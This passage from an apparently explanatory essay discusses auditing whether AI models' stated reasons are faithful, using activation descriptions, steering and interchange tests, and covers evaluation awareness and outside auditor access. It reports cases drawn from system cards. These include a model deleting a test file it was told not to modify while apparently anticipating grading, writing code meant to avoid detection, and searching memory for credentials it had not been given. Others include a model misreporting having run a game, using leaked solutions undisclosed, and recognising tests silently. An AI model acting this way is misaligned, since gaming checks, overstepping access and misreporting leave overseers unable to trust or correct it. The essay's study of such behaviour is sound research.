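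They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing an omitted reason. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. This produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. Since the edit changed "reward" to "penalty" and named no number, the result is evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

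### Measuring and suppressing awareness of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same descriptions to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any token's description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's own text never showed such awareness.

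For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the 95 percent interval for this background rate runs from 1 to 13 percent, so a result just above 5 percent is weak evidence. The measure also moved as expected, which is more convincing. It rose when the researchers added a vector for being tested to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote eleven evaluations to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all of them, although some of the differences could be noise. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare evaluations, but a score of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

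Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment that suppressed these representations. Researchers built three vectors by subtracting activations on matched prompts. The first contrasted agents that did and did not recognise a test, the second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that did and did not behave differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer while the model worked through simulated scenarios. As controls, they used vectors from contrasts unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

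Suppressing the three vectors made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without intervention.

These results also bear on stated reasons. Suppose a model refuses a request and explains that the request could hurt someone. If suppressing test awareness removes many such refusals but the control vectors don't, the explanation is incomplete. Anthropic compared behaviour scores and did not check explanations in this way. The vectors may also represent something besides test awareness, such as general caution. An auditor could repeat the experiment with the Jacobian-lens vector for "test" to see whether a direction chosen differently gives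 the same result.

Anthropic reports that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Stated reasoning that differs from the internal descriptions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated search for such differences. An investigator based on Claude, with access to an autoencoder's descriptions, read transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning. It looked for places where the descriptions contradicted the model's stated reasoning or contained information that the model had not expressed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one of the six main themes, the model represented a user as having consented to a destructive action when the user had not.

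Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, lists ten patterns from a similar search. In one, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested it had already decided to. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues found similar early decisions with probes, then tested those decisions by steering.

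The table shows four cases from the three system cards.

| Model | What the model wrote | What the descriptions suggested | Causal test reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | It could delete a test file it had been told not to modify, because removing a file is different and this one was a redundant old version. | It expected the grading to prioritise the newer file. | No |
| Mythos Preview | Its unauthorised code would disable itself in order to keep later file comparisons clean. | It wanted to avoid detection. | No |
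| Opus 5 | It would include two overlapping expense charges and note the overlap. It then left out the note. | A grader might be lenient. | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | Its new strategy for a computer game had won in test runs. | It had never run the game. | Not needed, because it had no tools for running code |

Only the last case is settled, and the transcript alone would have settled it. In the others, the descriptions suggest a rival reason but don't show that it influenced what the model did. Anthropic says it did not test whether Mythos Preview's representation of a grader affected its actions. In the deleted-file case, the descriptions referred to grading at about 10 percent of tokens, but sparse autoencoder features showed no awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the descriptions more and suspects its set of features was too limited. But the system prompt had told the model that most of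 its reward would come from passing tests, so the descriptions might only reflect what the model had read.

The searches also can't show how often stated reasons are unfaithful. The investigator was looking for mismatches and searched transcripts that already seemed concerning, mostly from early versions of the models. The number of patterns found doesn't indicate how many cases there were.

Two other measures in the Mythos 5.1 card are relevant to stated reasons. One, called "unfaithful thinking", scores how much a model's reasoning would surprise someone who had read only its reply. It compares two texts, so a model that gave the same false reason in both would do well on it. The other resembles the hint experiments. Anthropic gave models coding tasks where the solution was already in the files, and 70.1 percent of the time Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. An auditor could run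 exchanges on these tasks to learn whether the model represents the source of its answer when it describes its work.

Anthropic has since continued its white-box work, the study of a model's internals. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, and its system card has a section on this work, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in a review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. All of these examples come from Anthropic, so they don't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind do before a release.

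### Turning a lead into a test

The deleted test file shows how an auditor could go further. If the model's stated reason is correct, the model would not have deleted the file if it had represented the file as still in use. If the rival reason is correct, the model would have deleted the file less often if it had not expected the grading to favour the newer file.

A long task like this has no single "advance" or "reject" decision to measure. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it studied destructive actions by Mythos Preview. It cut transcripts off just before the action and let the model continue many times, which gives a rate instead of a single event. Suppose the model deletes the file in 60 of 100 continuations. The auditor then replaces the grading information in the original run with that from a run whose system prompt says nobody will grade the work. If deletions fall to 25 with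 this exchange but only to 57 with a control, the model's expectation of being graded affected its decision to delete the file, and its stated reason was incomplete. The auditor would also exchange the information about whether the file is in use, and would repeat both tests on other transcripts, since 100 continuations of one transcript cover only one situation.

The deletion might have become likely long before the cut, which the auditor can check by cutting the transcript at several points. If 5 percent of continuations from the start of the task end in a deletion, 50 percent do so after the test fails, and 60 percent do so just before the deletion, most of the increase happened when the test failed, so the auditor should make the exchange there. After that point, the model's written reasoning may keep the deletion likely, and the auditor has to separate the effect of that text from the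 effect of the internal representations, as with any chain of thought.

The direction and strength of an intervention also matter. In another transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. Anthropic steered a sparse autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code". Reducing the feature made the search less common because the model no longer considered it. Increasing the feature also made it less common, because the model recognised the danger and refused. An auditor who tried only one direction could conclude that awareness of risk caused the search or that it prevented the search, depending on the direction. An auditor therefore needs to test both directions at several strengths and read what the model does instead.

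This case also shows why reading an internal state is a poor way to predict an action. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 appeared to be aware that some reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. A probe for rule-breaking could be active when a model is about to break a rule, when it is about to refuse, or when it is reading about someone else who broke one. While monitoring Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading or writing fiction about the concept. An auditor should compare the probe's readings in matched situations where the model did and did not take the action.

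### What the audit requires

An audit of stated reasons needs more than a tool for reading activations:

- The auditor must be able to read and overwrite activations during a run, which ordinary access to a commercial model does not allow.
- Each claim needs pairs of inputs for which the stated reason and its rivals predict different results.
- Someone has to choose which decisions to audit. The best candidates are those where a false reason would change what people do, such as refusals in safety tests, destructive actions, and decisions about jobs or loans.
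- The audit needs computing time for the exchanges and usually much more for finding the subspaces.
- It needs staff who understand both the decision and the model.

As an illustration, suppose an auditor tests 10 claims at 5 layers and 3 token positions, with 500 input pairs for each claim. There are 4 conditions: the exchange itself, a random control, a scrambled-label control, and the exchange with later neurons clamped to their usual ranges. The total is

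10 × 5 × 3 × 500 × 4 = 300,000 exchanges.

If each run reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200, the model reads 600 million tokens in total and writes 60 million. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, the runs would cost $4,800 plus $2,400, or $7,200. This is a rough estimate, because the systems that serve commercial models are built for speed and may run much more slowly when someone alters activations.

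Finding the subspaces would cost more, about $36,000 at 2,000 tokens per run and the same price for reading. The plan has 150 combinations of claim, layer and position. If DAS uses 5,000 training exchanges for each, it needs 750,000 in total. Training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so the search is equivalent to about 2.25 million ordinary runs.

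The auditor can save money by choosing one location for each claim on a separate set of inputs and running the final exchanges only there, which reduces their number from 300,000 to 20,000. But a search that tests too few layers could miss the right location. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the rhyme that Opus 4.6 had planned for a poem, replacing the activation at the end of the first line had no effect. The same method worked reliably on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

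Auditing long agent tasks costs far more. With transcripts of 100,000 tokens, the 300,000 exchanges would mean reading 30 billion tokens and cost $240,000, unless the auditor stored and reused the computation for the text before each exchange. Describing activations in words is also slow. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took 1.5 days on 16 graphics processors, after an initial stage of training on written summaries.

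Staff time may be the tighter limit. If one specialist needs a week to write and check the input pairs for each claim, ten claims take 70 days. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 system card 39 days after the Opus 5 system card, and released Fable 5.2 another 69 days later. An audit that starts when training ends would often finish too late. The auditor could prepare the inputs in advance and reuse them for each new model, but would still have to find the subspaces again.

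A reason that was faithful in an early version of a model may no longer be faithful in the released one. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training. Auditing an early version saves time, and the white-box analyses of Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all relied wholly or mainly on early versions. An auditor who does the same should at least repeat the most important exchanges on the final version.

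### Models that notice the intervention

A model may also detect that someone has altered its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite research by Jack Lindsey, who found that models can sometimes report the content of a vector added to their activations. If the screening model detects something odd, it might become more cautious and reject more applicants, or write an explanation of the oddity, and neither response would show how it normally decides.

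To check whether the model is reacting to the disturbance caused by the intervention, the auditor can repeat some runs and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual about its processing. Suppose it answers yes in 30 percent of runs with the exchange, 28 percent with the random control and 2 percent with no intervention. The model is then probably responding to the disturbance, and the auditor should try a weaker or more precise intervention. Discarding the runs where the model answered yes could distort the results, because the exchanged information may have had its largest effect in those runs. It is better to report the results with and without them. A model that answers no may still have reacted to the change.

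A model can also recognise an audit from its inputs. Before the release of Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether the model could distinguish records of real use from imitations. In a report that Anthropic reproduces, the institute found that Opus 5 was right in 95 percent of pairwise comparisons, up from 88 percent for Mythos 5. Opus 5 rarely mentioned that it might be in a test unless asked. The institute warns that models may recognise a test and act on this without saying so, and that good behaviour in its evaluations may therefore not carry over to real use. This is another reason to audit the screening model with the employer's actual prompt, and with real résumés where privacy rules allow.

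### Access for outside auditors

Outside testers often have more access to a model than its customers do, but they may not have enough to swap activations. The UK AI Security Institute had access to Opus 5's full chain of thought when it tested the model's behaviour. Testers with that access can find contradictions between the model's reasoning and its actions, but they cannot test what caused either.

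Two sets of agreements in late 2026 gave some outsiders a larger role. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, and the AI evaluation groups Apollo Research and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

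The agreement for an audit of stated reasons should explicitly allow assessors to overwrite activations, because permission to read documents and talk to staff does not by itself let them do so. Redactions could remove the layer or the input pairs that another researcher would need to check a result. A delay could postpone a finding until after the release it was meant to inform.

If a developer won't give outsiders access to a model's internals, the outsiders could specify the exchanges and let the developer run them. They would code the conditions so that the developer's staff could not tell which exchange should support the model's stated reason. They could also ask for the same exchanges on a few models with planted reasons. This arrangement protects against wishful interpretation but not against a developer who deliberately changes the results.

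### Release evidence or a source of leads

White-box findings already contribute indirectly to release decisions. The safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the premise that the company's alignment assessment makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely. Such assessments include the searches with autoencoder descriptions. The report also acknowledges, as a limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic concluded that the ten patterns in Mythos 5.1 resembled those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. That conclusion depends partly on the descriptions, and nobody has measured how accurately they describe a model's motives.

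Supporters of using exchanges as release evidence can argue that exchanges improve on this because each one tests a specific claim, has controls, and can produce a result that contradicts what the developer hoped to find. Without exchanges, a developer has to rely on the model's own account or on an uncertain description of its internal state, and waiting for perfect tools would not make either more reliable.

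The main argument against using the full audit before release is that nobody knows how often it is wrong on the largest models. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, it misses 20 percent of unfaithful reasons and wrongly flags 10 percent of faithful ones, and that 2 of the 10 claims under audit are false. If the errors are independent, the audit has a 36 percent chance (1 − 0.8²) of missing at least one false claim and a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of wrongly flagging at least one of the eight true ones. Blocking a release whenever any claim failed would therefore often mean blocking it over a true claim, and approving a release whenever every claim passed would let some false reasons through.

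Formal use of the audit would also give developers an incentive to train models to pass it. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its monitoring of internal features had revealed, but it never used those features directly as a training signal. If it had, the model could have learned to avoid activating the features without changing its behaviour. A model trained to pass an audit could learn to avoid the audited subspaces in the same way.

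For now, these arguments support giving more weight to an audit's failures than to its passes. If an exchange suggests that a stated reason is false, and editing the input confirms that the omitted factor changes decisions, the developer has good evidence of a problem and should fix or disclose it before release. If only the exchange suggests a problem, the result warrants more tests. A pass supports only the particular claim tested, for inputs like those in the audit, and is not a reason to remove other safeguards such as human review of rejected applicants.

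### What an audit report should disclose

Readers can judge a result only if they know how the auditor obtained it. A report should include:

1. The exact version of the model, any differences from the released version, and the prompt and tools it had.
2. Every stated reason the auditor considered, including those too vague to test, and how the auditor chose which decisions to audit.
3. The precise claim behind each reason, the rival explanations, and the results that would have refuted it, with the date when the auditor fixed them.
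4. How the auditor made the input pairs, and examples of them. If publishing all the pairs would let a developer train on them, the auditor can hold some back for later audits.
5. Every layer, position and subspace the auditor tried, with the failures as well as the one in the final test.
6. The number of exchanges in each direction, the size of each effect with its interval, and the same figures for the controls.
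7. The results of editing the inputs, which readers can compare with the effects of the exchanges.
8. The checks for hidden pathways, and how often the model said that it had noticed an intervention.
9. The miss rate and false alarm rate on models with planted reasons, how similar those models are to the audited one, and how often the audit reached no verdict.
10. Any use of the audit's inputs, subspaces or results in training the model.
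11. Who ran the exchanges, who paid for them, what access the auditor had, and whether the developer redacted or delayed anything.
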